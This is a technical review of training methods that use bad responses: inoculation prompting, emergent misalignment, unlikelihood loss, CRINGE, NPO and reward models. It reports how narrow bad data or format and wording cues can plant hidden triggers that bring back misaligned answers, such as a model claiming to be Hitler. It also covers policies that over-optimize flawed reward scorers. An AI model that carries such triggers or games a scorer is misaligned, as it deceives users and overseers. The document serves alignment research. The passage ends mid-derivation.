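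Tan and colleagues found one exception to this prediction. GPT-4.1 developed a preference for owls after training on lists of numbers written by a version of itself that had been told to love owls. A training prompt that told the model it hated owls prevented the preference, while one that told it to love birds did not. The model may respond to a particular word more than to the meaning of the whole instruction.

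The two lines of research agree about insecure code itself. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every insecure program in training. Without this prompt, the trained model seldom gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, but it still wrote highly insecure code. Enkhbayar measured only the code, not answers to unrelated questions. Wichers and colleagues, by contrast, tested cheating programs with a prompt that described the exact habit they wanted to prevent, and it reduced that habit. Developers therefore can't rely on a prompt requesting general malice to prevent a specific fault.

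### Narrow bad data can affect unrelated answers

Training a model on bad responses in one area can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models on insecure code, and GPT-4o also showed it after training on bad car-maintenance advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of the test questions, and to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks. The bad behaviour had spread well beyond code, but it was still most common on prompts that resembled the training data.

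Dubiński and colleagues then tested whether adding good responses removes the effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with helpful conversations, then asked the models eight general questions. Even when 90% of the training data were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers at most 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 at most 2.1%. But when a system prompt told the models to format their answers as Python strings, the rates rose to 25.0% and 43.3%. With the same prompt and only 20% insecure code, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2%.

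None of these responses had quality labels, but the models could tell the two kinds of data apart by format and appear to have used the format as a label. The same thing happened with subject matter when Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on poisonous fish recipes mixed with harmless recipes for other dishes. With 20% of the recipes poisonous, 8.7% of the model's answers were harmful when it was told that the user was bored on a fishing trip, and none were harmful when the user was bored on a road trip.

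If the bad responses in a mixed dataset cluster around one format, topic or source, the model may learn to misbehave on prompts that resemble the bad data, even if every response is labelled correctly. Ordinary tests would miss this unless they included similar prompts.

### When the bad behaviour comes back

Inoculated models have the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless personal facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, together with about 3,000 ordinary examples. The questions about these facts all requested an unusual answer format. When the model was later asked for its name in this format, 31% of its answers identified it as Hitler.

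Dubiński and colleagues then added the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. Without the prompt at test time, seven of the ten resulting models claimed to be Hitler at most 1% of the time. The inoculation failed in one model. In the other nine, restoring the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%, well above the rate without inoculation. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also led to the claim in a substantial share of answers. With a different training prompt, only close copies of that prompt brought the behaviour back, so the danger depends heavily on the training prompt's wording.

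Models inoculated against the effects of insecure code also gave misaligned answers when given harmless instructions, including one to be truth-seeking. The same instructions had no such effect on the original model or one trained on secure code.

A dedicated control token does not fully confine bad behaviour to the context it marks. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a new token to mark a "quarantine" in which the model could give risky advice. Ordinary words that hinted at quarantine, a sandbox or a simulation still raised the misalignment rate, from 0.21 to between 0.38 and 0.51 on questions like those in training, and from 0.17 to between 0.27 and 0.37 on other questions. Prompts that negated the label often triggered the behaviour too.

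*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a possible explanation. In Qwen2.5 models, prompts brought back more bad behaviour when the model's internal activity was closer to its activity on the training prompt. Similarity in internal activity predicted the effect better than similarity in wording. The evidence is only a correlation, but it could help a developer choose which prompts to test before releasing a model.

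### Making the separation stronger

Training on good responses to the right prompts can limit when the bad behaviour appears. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) added training prompts that did not request the bad trait, including negated versions of the request. Leaving out the negated prompts increased average leakage across six experiments. A developer who labels bad responses could also train the model on good responses to prompts that mention or deny the label.

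*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tried to make the label harder to trigger by using a learned internal state that typed text cannot easily reproduce. This reduced leakage when the bad behaviour was cheating on tests. But it did worse than ordinary inoculation at preventing agreement with wrong answers, and the label itself made most models abusive in the Reddit task.

Training on the model's own responses can also help. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 with a prompt that asked for obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, training it on answers written by either GPT-4.1 itself or Qwen3-32B. When they restored the exact prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. Training on the model's own answers also substantially reduced misaligned answers in DeepSeek-V3.1, but not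 in Qwen3-32B.

This may partly explain why Anthropic reported better results with reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in that setting. Mallen adds in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that general requests for bad behaviour worked well there, whereas SFT needed requests that described the exact fault. A developer with old logs has only off-policy responses, and must also know what is wrong with them before writing the prompt.

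Including the reasoning behind a bad response may reduce leakage further. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on wrong trivia answers from Qwen3-32B, which had written some of them after reasoning about the request. When tested with the training prompt, DeepSeek gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time after training on answers written without reasoning, 6.3% after training on answers written with reasoning that was then removed, and 3.1% when the reasoning was kept. The reasoning often explained that the user wanted a wrong answer, which may have made the model less likely to learn a general tendency to deceive. But most of the reduction occurred even with the reasoning removed, so the way Qwen wrote the answers, or the empty reasoning markers left in them, must also have mattered.

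## What happens when training pushes bad responses down?

Developers can train a model to give bad responses lower probability, instead of filtering them out or training the model to imitate them under a label. Because the model isn't trained to produce these responses, there is no labelled bad behaviour to leak into ordinary use. But the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to one, so making a bad response less likely makes others more likely, and those aren't always good.

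### The unlikelihood loss

For a bad option with probability p_b, the unlikelihood loss is

loss = −log(1 − p_b).

It is zero if the model never picks the option and 0.92 if the model picks the option 60% of the time, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 100%.

In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues proposed this loss to stop language models from repeating themselves. They trained a model on Wikipedia articles in the usual way, then had it continue passages by always choosing the most likely next word. About 44% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with less than 1% in human text.

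They chose the words to push down in two ways. The token-level version penalizes every word that has already appeared in the passage, except the correct next word. In the sequence-level version, the model writes a continuation and training penalizes the words that belong to repeated phrases. They combined both with ordinary training on correct text:

loss = −log p(correct token) − α · Σ log(1 − p(bad token)),

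where α sets the weight of the bad tokens. The table shows the results, with lower perplexity indicating better prediction of real text:

| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 44.2% | 25.6 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 26.9 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 13.7% | 25.4 |
| Both | 5.8% | 26.7 |

The sequence-level stage needed only 1,500 updates. Human raters preferred the model trained with both versions to the original in 82% of comparisons. The method had two advantages that a developer using old chat logs usually lacks. A simple rule could identify the exact words at fault, and in the sequence-level version the model had just written those words.

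### Where the probability goes

The gradients show what happens to the other options. A small rise in the bad option's logit raises p_b at a rate of p_b(1 − p_b), and a small rise in another option's logit lowers p_b at a rate of p_b p_j, where p_j is that option's probability. The loss itself rises with p_b at a rate of 1/(1 − p_b). Multiplying these together gives the slopes of the loss:

- for the bad option: p_b
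- for each other option j: −p_b p_j / (1 − p_b)

A step of size 1 lowers the bad option's logit by p_b and raises the other logits by a total of p_b, divided among them in proportion to their current probabilities.

In the three-response example, suppose the model starts with the proportions in the data and takes one step of size 1 against B, the plausible but wrong response. B's logit falls by 0.60. The logit of the sound response A rises by 0.60 × 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.45, and that of the abusive response C rises by 0.15. After the softmax, the probabilities are:

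| Response | Before | After one step against B |
|---|---|---|
| A, sound | 30% | 51% |
| B, plausible but wrong | 60% | 36% |
| C, abusive | 10% | 13% |

The abusive response, C, gains probability because the loss contains no information about what the model should do instead. A gains more than C only because the model already preferred A. After ten steps, A is at 86% and B is at 5%, but C is still at 9%, so abuse is almost as common as before.

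Labelling C as bad too doesn't solve the problem immediately. Suppose the developer trains on all the records at once, with SFT on A and the unlikelihood loss on B and C, and weights each response by its share of the data. The first step takes A to 52%, B to 37% and C to 11%. The push against C is weak because C is rare, and C also receives some of the probability taken from B. With enough steps, both bad responses disappear and the model always gives A.

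Filtering leads to the same result on this prompt. The methods differ when a prompt has no good response in the dataset, because filtering would remove that prompt entirely. The unlikelihood loss can still make the recorded bad responses less likely, but the remaining responses that were already most probable under the model will replace them, whether or not they are good.

### Gradient ascent keeps pushing

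A simpler way to push down a bad response is to reverse the sign of the SFT loss, so that training minimizes log p_b. Researchers call this gradient ascent because it increases the loss that SFT minimizes. A step of size 1 lowers the bad option's logit by 1 − p_b and raises the logit of every other option j by p_j.

These changes have the same proportions as those from the unlikelihood loss, but a different size. The unlikelihood step equals the gradient ascent step multiplied by the odds of the bad option, p_b / (1 − p_b). When the bad option's probability is 60%, the odds are 1.5, so the unlikelihood step is larger. At 1%, the unlikelihood step lowers the bad option's logit by only 0.01, while gradient ascent lowers it by 0.99. As the bad option becomes rarer, the unlikelihood step shrinks and the gradient ascent step grows.

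Unlike SFT, gradient ascent has no optimum to converge to, because the log-probability of a bad response can fall without limit. Training therefore keeps changing the model long after it has effectively stopped producing that response.

### The squeezing effect

Those continued changes can damage good responses. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) analyses a single gradient ascent step on a softmax and proves that the bad option always loses probability and the likeliest of the other options always gains. The remaining options often lose probability too, even though training doesn't push them down directly. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, because training squeezes most of the freed probability into the likeliest alternative.

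To see how this happens, suppose a developer pushes down C, the abusive response, and leaves A and B alone. The first step of gradient ascent raises A's logit by 0.3 and B's by 0.6. A's logit has risen, but B's has risen more, so A ends up with a smaller share:

| Training against C only | A, sound | B, plausible but wrong | C, abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Gradient ascent, 1 step | 26% | 71% | 3% |
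| Gradient ascent, 5 steps | 2% | 98% | under 0.1% |
| Unlikelihood loss, 5 steps | 29% | 66% | 6% |

Five steps of gradient ascent against the abusive response, C, almost eliminate the sound answer. The unlikelihood loss moves probability in the same direction, but much more slowly, because C is already rare.

Ren and Sutherland found that squeezing tends to be worse when the bad response is already unlikely and when the model strongly favours one option. Both conditions are common when developers train on old logs. A fine-tuned model strongly favours one token at most positions, and another model or a person may have written a response that it would almost never produce. A bad response that the current model wrote itself is usually more likely, so pushing it down does less damage.

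Researchers trained small Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with DPO, which pushes down the rejected response in each pair as part of its training. They used 5,000 pairs from each of two public datasets and tracked the probabilities of many kinds of response. The gap between the preferred and rejected responses widened, as intended, but both became less likely over time, as did rephrased versions of each and unrelated sentences.

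To find where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland measured the log-probability of the text formed by taking the model's most likely token at every position in the preferred response. Its average rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. During ordinary SFT, the log-probability of the preferred responses had risen less, from −130 to −90. The most likely tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability may explain why some models start repeating phrases after such training.

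Their remedy was to run SFT on both the preferred and the rejected responses, making the rejected ones more likely before DPO pushed them down. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one trained only on the preferred responses, winning 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude 3. The probability of the model's most likely text also rose more slowly, which supports the explanation. The win rates are weaker evidence, because the extra SFT also gave the model twice as many responses to learn from.

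*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) also finds squeezing in models that read both images and text, and traces it to "easy negatives", which are bad responses that the model already considers unlikely but whose gradients remain large and noisy. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to errors that grow quickly in directions where the loss curves steeply, and proposes a training method that penalizes such curvature. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that similar negative gradients occur in reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO.

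The proof covers a single training step that pushes down one bad option, with no good examples involved. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* that the result may not describe a whole training run that combines good and bad examples.

### Most words in a bad response are harmless

Usually only a few tokens in a bad response are wrong. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the only mistake is the last word. If a developer has one label for the whole response and applies the unlikelihood loss to every token, training also lowers the probability of "The", "capital" and "is".

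The harmless words can even receive the strongest push, because the push on each word equals the probability the model gives it. Suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 98% in this sentence and "Sydney" 40%. A step of size 1 lowers the logit of "is" by 0.98 and that of "Sydney" by 0.40. Predictable words such as "is" make the sentence grammatical, so pushing them down can make the text less fluent without correcting the factual error.

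Good responses that contain the same words provide some protection. Suppose a word appears at the same point in a share g of good responses and a share b of bad ones. Setting the slope of the combined loss to zero gives the probability at which the word settles:

p = g / (g + αb).

If A, B and C all began with the same word, then g would be 0.3 and b would be 0.7. At α = 1, the model would use that opening word in only 30% of its responses, and the other 70% would begin with words that no record contains. Lowering α to 0.1 would raise the opening word's share to 81%, but would also weaken the push against the real mistakes. Gradient ascent with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 would be worse, because the push against the opening word would outweigh the support for it and drive its probability towards zero.

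This may explain the mixed results for unlikelihood training in earlier experiments. It beat Quark at reducing repetition, where the faulty words are easy to identify, but did clearly worse than Chain of Hindsight when trained on pairs of whole summaries.

### Director: a separate judgement for every word

One way to protect harmless words is to train a model to recognise bad text separately from training it to write. *DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) adds a second output layer, or head, to a language model. The usual head predicts the next token, while the new one is a classifier that estimates, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that the text would count as good if that token came next. The two heads share the rest of the network, and training alternates between ordinary text for the first and labelled examples for the second.

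When the model writes, it combines the two heads:

P(token) = P_language(token) · P_good(token)^γ / Z.

Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and γ controls how much the classifier counts. At γ = 1, the formula gives the same product that Bayes' rule gave for conditional training. With the careless rater, who passed A 90% of the time and B 30%, the model would again give A 60% of the time and B 40%. Users can raise γ without further training. At γ = 3, A would rise to 93% and B would fall to 7%.

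Director handles the shared opening word much better than the unlikelihood loss does, because a low classifier score has little effect on a word with no likely alternative. Suppose the language head gives the shared word a probability of 99%. The classifier scores it 0.3, because it appeared mostly in bad responses during training, and gives unfamiliar openings a neutral 0.5. Multiplying probability by score gives 0.297 for the shared word and 0.005 for all the others combined, so the model still uses the shared word 98% of the time.

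Arora and colleagues tested Director on a dialogue model with 400 million parameters, using abusive Wikipedia comments as prompts. A separately trained classifier judged 90.3% of Director's replies safe, compared with 60.7% for the original model. On 150 prompts, human raters judged 107 of Director's replies safe, compared with 54 of the original model's.

FUDGE, an earlier method that uses a separate classifier to rescore likely tokens as the model writes, reached only 62.8%. It also took about 2 seconds per reply, while Director took 0.3. Director's main drawback is its new head, which makes the method harder to add to existing models and software.

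### The CRINGE loss: pushing down one word and raising another

Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, looked for a method that changed only the loss function. Good responses still go through ordinary SFT. For each token of a bad response, the software looks at the model's k likeliest next tokens, excluding the bad one, and samples one of them according to its probability. The loss compares the two logits:

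loss = log(1 + exp(s_bad − s_alternative)).

The developer multiplies this by a weight α and adds it to the SFT loss. CRINGE stands for "ContRastive Iterative Negative GEneration".

The slope equals p_bad / (p_bad + p_alternative). A step lowers the bad token's logit by this amount, raises the alternative's by the same amount and leaves all other logits unchanged. In the example, if the bad response is B and the software samples A as the alternative, the slope is 0.60/0.90, or 0.67. One step then takes A to 59%, B to 31% and C to just over 10%. C gains almost nothing, whereas the unlikelihood loss raised it to 13%.

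The result depends heavily on which alternative is sampled. With k = 2, the software would sample C a quarter of the time, and that step would raise the probability of the abusive response from 10% to 30%. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the model is already good enough to suggest reasonable alternatives. Setting k to 1 would avoid C here, but the model's top choice can also be wrong.

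CRINGE also penalizes a bad token more strongly than the unlikelihood loss does when the model spreads probability over many possible next tokens. Suppose the bad token and the alternative each have a probability of 5%. The unlikelihood loss lowers the bad token's logit by 0.05, but CRINGE lowers it by 0.5. CRINGE's strength depends on the bad token's probability relative to the alternatives, not on its overall probability. This could be an advantage in conversation, where many next words are often possible.

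However, CRINGE doesn't distinguish the harmless tokens in a bad response from the harmful ones. It still lowers the probability of "is" in the sentence about Australia and raises the probability of a likely substitute. The substitute will usually fit the grammar, which should limit the damage.

### CRINGE in several rounds

The "iterative" part of the name refers to a loop that resembles Quark:

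1. The developer trains the model on the good and bad responses.
2. The model writes new responses to the training prompts.
3. A classifier labels them good or bad.
4. The developer adds them to the dataset and trains the model again.

If training mistakenly chooses C as an alternative and the model starts to produce it more often, the classifier can label C as bad, and the next round of the loop will push it down. The loop also supplies bad responses that the current model is likely to write. Adolphs and colleagues found that two rounds were enough for a significant improvement.

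CRINGE was compared with other methods on three tasks. The safety task used the abusive Wikipedia comments, and the contradiction task used conversations in which a model might contradict something it had said earlier. Both started from a model with 400 million parameters. The third task was general conversation, where a 2.7-billion-parameter model learned from people's positive and negative feedback on about 22,000 conversations.

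Reranking generates several replies and returns the one a classifier scores highest. F1 measures how many words a reply shares with a human reply, on a scale from 0 to 100. It is a crude measure, since a good reply may use completely different words.

| Method | Safe replies | Replies without contradictions | General conversation, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.4% | 79.3% | 14.9 |
| Reranking | 74.6% | 87.0% | 16.0 |
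| Unlikelihood loss | 86.7% | 92.3% | 17.5 |
| Director | 95.2% | 94.7% | 16.8 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 95.3% | 17.8 |
| CRINGE, several rounds | 99.9% | 96.5% | 17.8 |

Reranking gave the smallest improvement on all three tasks. It can only choose among the replies the model produces, so it fails when all of them are bad, whereas the other methods change how the model writes.

One round of CRINGE made replies about eight percentage points safer than the unlikelihood loss did, and roughly matched Director. CRINGE beat unlikelihood by three points on contradictions and by only 0.3 on general conversation. A version of Director whose two heads shared their parameters scored 17.5 on general conversation, the same as unlikelihood. The unlikelihood loss was therefore still useful even with one label per response. In the safety and contradiction tests, models trained with it also had F1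 scores on ordinary conversation no lower than the starting model's, so any damage to harmless words must have been limited.

The 99.9% score warrants more caution because the same classifier labelled the new replies between rounds and judged safety in the final test. The model may have learned to score well on that particular classifier. When Adolphs and colleagues repeated the safety test with Perspective API, CRINGE again performed strongly. On general conversation, the extra training improved results on familiar topics but lowered F1 from 18.4 to 17.8 on new ones, possibly because of overfitting.

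The comparison also lacks a model fine-tuned on only the good examples, so it can show which method used the labelled data best, but not how much of the improvement came from the bad responses.

### Negative preference optimization: easing off as the response disappears

Researchers saw the dangers of gradient ascent most clearly in machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget particular data, such as private information. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Negative Preference Optimization* using TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on the whole collection, then tried to make it forget some of the authors.

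Gradient ascent caused "catastrophic collapse". In a test of making a model forget 1% of the authors in a dataset, forgetting was best after six steps and then became drastically worse. In longer runs, the model's general ability fell quickly towards zero, and it wrote gibberish. A developer could try to stop training at the right step, but that step varied from case to case.

Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), is DPO without the preferred response. For a bad response y to a prompt x, the loss is

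loss = (2/β) · log(1 + (π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))^β),

where π₀ is the model before this training and β is a positive number that controls how quickly the push fades. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) notes that the loss has a lower bound, unlike that of gradient ascent. Its gradient is the gradient ascent step multiplied by a weight:

weight = 2π^β / (π^β + π₀^β).

The weight is 1 at the start, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. At β = 1, the weight falls to 0.18 when the response is ten times less likely than before, and to 0.02 when it is a hundred times less likely. At β = 0.1, the weight is still 0.77 when the response is a hundred times less likely. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

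Zhang and colleagues studied a simplified setting, a type of logistic regression. They proved that the model's distance from its starting point grows in proportion to the number of training steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

NPO slows squeezing but does not prevent it. Five NPO steps against C at β = 1 would leave A at 18%, B at 81% and C at 0.6%. Gradient ascent left A at only 2%, while the unlikelihood loss left it at 29% but removed much less of C.

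The weight also partly protects harmless words, because it depends on the probability of the whole response. If "Sydney" becomes a hundred times less likely and the other words' probabilities stay the same, the whole sentence also becomes a hundred times less likely. At β = 1, the push against every word in the sentence then falls to 2% of its original strength. The unlikelihood loss scores each token separately, so it would keep pushing down "is" as long as that word remained likely.

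Zhang and colleagues measured forgetting by comparing the model with one never trained on the forgotten authors. They counted a method as successful if a statistical test did not clearly distinguish the two, which is weaker than showing that they behave alike. Only versions of NPO passed when forgetting 5% of the authors. At 10%, only NPO combined with SFT on the remaining authors passed while largely preserving general ability. After they adjusted the balance between the two losses, this combination also passed at 50% and 90%.

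The SFT part preserved general ability, and it also improved forgetting as Zhang and colleagues raised its weight from 0 to 2, although forgetting became worse again at 5. They suggest that SFT preserves sentence structure while NPO removes the particular facts. The good responses in a mixed dataset can play the same role as the SFT part.

After training with the combined method, the model answered questions about the authors it was trained to forget in fluent sentences with incorrect details. In unlearning, that is a success, because a model that had never read about those authors would also have to guess. But a developer who pushes down a wrong answer to a mathematics problem wants the model to give the right one, and NPO gives the model no more information about the right answer than the unlikelihood loss does.

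## What does a learned reward model get from bad responses?

When training lowers a language model's probability of giving a bad response, that probability moves to other responses the model was already likely to give. A reward model only scores text, so lowering its score for a bad response doesn't move probability between responses.

### Training on pairs or on single labels

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, r, at the end of a response. To train it on pairwise comparisons, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for predicting which of two items a judge will prefer. As Lambert explains, the formula gives each item a positive strength, and an item's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths. If the strengths are exp(r), then

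P(good beats bad) = exp(r_good) / [exp(r_good) + exp(r_bad)] = σ(r_good − r_bad),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability:

loss = log(1 + exp(r_bad − r_good)).

In the three-response example, suppose 90% of judges prefer the sound response A to the plausible but wrong response B, and 95% prefer B to the abusive response C. A reward model that fits these judgements scores A about 2.2 above B and B about 2.9 above C. It therefore predicts that 99.4% of judges would prefer A to C, even if nobody compared them. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, and adding 10 to every score would leave them unchanged, so the scores rank the responses without showing which are acceptable.

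Each training step pushes the two scores apart in proportion to the probability the model gives to the wrong order. This probability is 0.5 at the start and 0.01 once the model gives the right order 99%, so easy pairs soon contribute little. Some developers also train on how strong each preference is. Llama 2's reward model was trained to leave a wider gap between the two scores when the preference was strong, but Lambert notes that Llama 3 dropped this margin because it brought diminishing improvements.

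When each response is labeled good or bad on its own, the loss is −log σ(r) for a good response and −log(1 − σ(r)) for a bad one, where r is the reward model's score. A score of zero means the two labels are equally likely. If a careless rater labels response A good 90% of the time and response B good 30% of the time, A's score settles at 2.2 and B's at −0.85. Developers train such models on correctness labels for mathematics and code.

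Both kinds of training need worse responses. If the developer deleted B and C, the model could keep lowering the single-label loss by raising the score of every text, regardless of content. Pairs of good answers could still teach the model to pick the slightly better one, but not to recognize errors.

### Ranking compared with imitation

A model trained by SFT on good responses can also rank responses by the probability it assigns to each. Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, studied when a reward model ranks better than such a model. Using a dataset of response pairs, they trained one model to imitate the good response in each pair and another with the Bradley–Terry loss on both responses, then tested both models on new examples.

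The answer depended on the type of data:

| Type of data | Datasets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked by quality | Summaries, likely continuations of events, pleasantness of situations | Reward model clearly better |
| Right or wrong | Python code, missing words in passages, four sets of ethical judgements | About equal |

In their most detailed experiment, on code, Askell and colleagues collected about 500,000 Python functions that came with tests, had models write eight new versions of each, and paired versions that passed with versions that failed. In the final evaluation, the reward models and the imitation models each ranked 100 new versions of a function, and their top choices were correct about equally often. Askell and colleagues note that earlier work on mathematics problems had found a larger advantage for reward models. They suggest that their imitation models were unusually strong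 because they had already seen a lot of Python.

They explain the advantage on ranked data by noting that a developer using imitation must either train on only the very best responses or imitate many mediocre ones. In the three-response example, imitating the winner of every pair means imitating B whenever it beats C. A reward model learns from that pair only that C is worse than B, and learns from other pairs that B is worse than A.

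All these tests measured ranking, so they don't show which method would produce a better chatbot. Dividing tasks into ranked and binary is also partly a matter of judgement, since code that passes its tests can still vary in quality.

Binary data did better than rankings in another experiment, where Askell and colleagues first trained reward models on large public collections from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. They turned each ranked pair into two comparisons by adding labels much like control tokens. The model had to score the better text higher with "GOOD" in front than with "BAD", and the worse text higher with "BAD" than with "GOOD". They then trained the models further on 500 pairs from a new task. Models that had started with these comparisons were about 5 percentage points more accurate than models that had started with the original rankings. Askell and colleagues think that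 a model has to unlearn a detailed ranking when the new task ranks things differently.

### Choosing the best of several samples

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, also called reranking, in which the policy generates n responses and the user receives the one with the highest score.

With a perfect scorer, the user gets A whenever a batch contains it, so four samples raise the chance of A from 30% to 76%. The user gets C only when all four samples are abusive, which happens one time in 10,000. Sixteen samples raise the chance of A to 99.7%, but the policy has to write n responses for every one that a user sees.

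The result depends on whether the scorer rates A above B. If it rated B higher, the user would get B from every batch that contained one, and drawing four samples would raise the share of B from 60% to 97%. A reward model trained only on comparisons with C would not be trained to rate A above B.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning builds the selection into the policy, so that it needs to write only one response. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, π_ref. This is OpenChat's objective with a different reference, usually the policy as it stood after SFT. The penalty keeps the policy close to text that the reward model can judge. The best possible policy has the same form as OpenChat's, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025)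 writes it:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

If the reference model matches the data exactly, this is the target distribution of reward-weighted regression (RWR). On the three recorded responses, reinforcement learning therefore takes far more compute than RWR without improving the result.

Any advantage a learned reward model has over RWR must come from responses outside the dataset. RWR can weight only the responses in the dataset, while a reward model can score any response the policy generates. Reinforcement learning also keeps sampling from the current policy, so the policy is scored on the mistakes it currently makes. This matters most at a low β, where RWR puts most of its weight on a few high-scoring responses, while reinforcement learning can train on new ones.

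Suppose the reference model gives 1% of its probability to a fourth response, D, which appears nowhere in the data. D is better than A, and the reward model correctly scores it 2:

| Response | Reward | Reference model | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Optimum at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, sound | 1 | 30% | 66% | 35% |
| B, plausible but wrong | 0 | 59% | 18% | 1% |
| C, abusive | −1 | 10% | under 1% | under 1% |
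| D, not in the data | 2 | 1% | 16% | 64% |

At β = 0.25, D becomes the most common response even though no record contains it. The bad responses contributed only by helping the reward model learn what makes an answer good.

### Over-optimizing an imperfect scorer

Suppose that D is as bad as C, perhaps a confident falsehood of a kind missing from the comparisons, but the reward model mistakenly scores it 2. The probabilities in the table stay the same. The average score keeps rising, from 0.22 in the reference model to 0.98 at β = 0.5 and 1.63 at β = 0.25. The true average reward rises from 0.19 to 0.49 and then falls to −0.29, which is worse than before training. Researchers call this fall in true reward while the score keeps rising over-optimization.

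Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimization without paying for human ratings. In place of human raters, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose score they treated as the "gold" score. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and measured the policies' gold scores.

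The gold score rose and then fell under both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original, these formulas fitted well:

- best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. In the best-of-n formula, the score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

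Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones made no difference. A reward model evidently needs many different bad responses, not repeated training on a few.

Random errors that follow a bell curve cannot explain why the gold score eventually fell. If they vary as much as the true scores do, half of any measured improvement is real, so more optimization still helps. For the true score to fall, some errors must be much larger than a bell curve would produce, or must depend on the kind of response, as with D.

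In these experiments, a KL penalty made the policy stop moving earlier but did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe amount of optimization grows with the number of comparisons, M. In a simplified model, they proved that

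gain ≤ s · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where s is the spread of the true scores, K is the KL divergence allowed and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a prompt. Allowing much more divergence than about ln(pM) brings no further gain, and it risks over-optimization. Ten times as many comparisons support only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they chose among up to 8,192 responses. The best gold score that the smallest reward model could reach closely followed √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, with an R² of 0.992 (1 would be a perfect fit). A curve based on log M fitted almost as well (0.990), but curves based on √M and M fitted much worse (0.803 and 0.571). The pattern was the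 same, with a slightly looser fit, when random noise reversed a third of the labels. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

The proof assumes that the quality of each response is unrelated to that of any other, so comparisons give no information about responses that weren't compared. Real reward models are meant to generalize to such responses, and the experiment is better evidence than the theory of how well they do. But Aouad and colleagues used a gold model instead of people and didn't train any policies. They also added comparisons by adding prompts, each with 300 pairs, so the result doesn't show what effect more bad responses to the same prompts would have.

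### DPO: using the policy as its own reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Their method starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x).

Every policy is thus the best policy for some reward, which can be read off from how far the policy has raised or lowered each response. Z(x) is hard to compute, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

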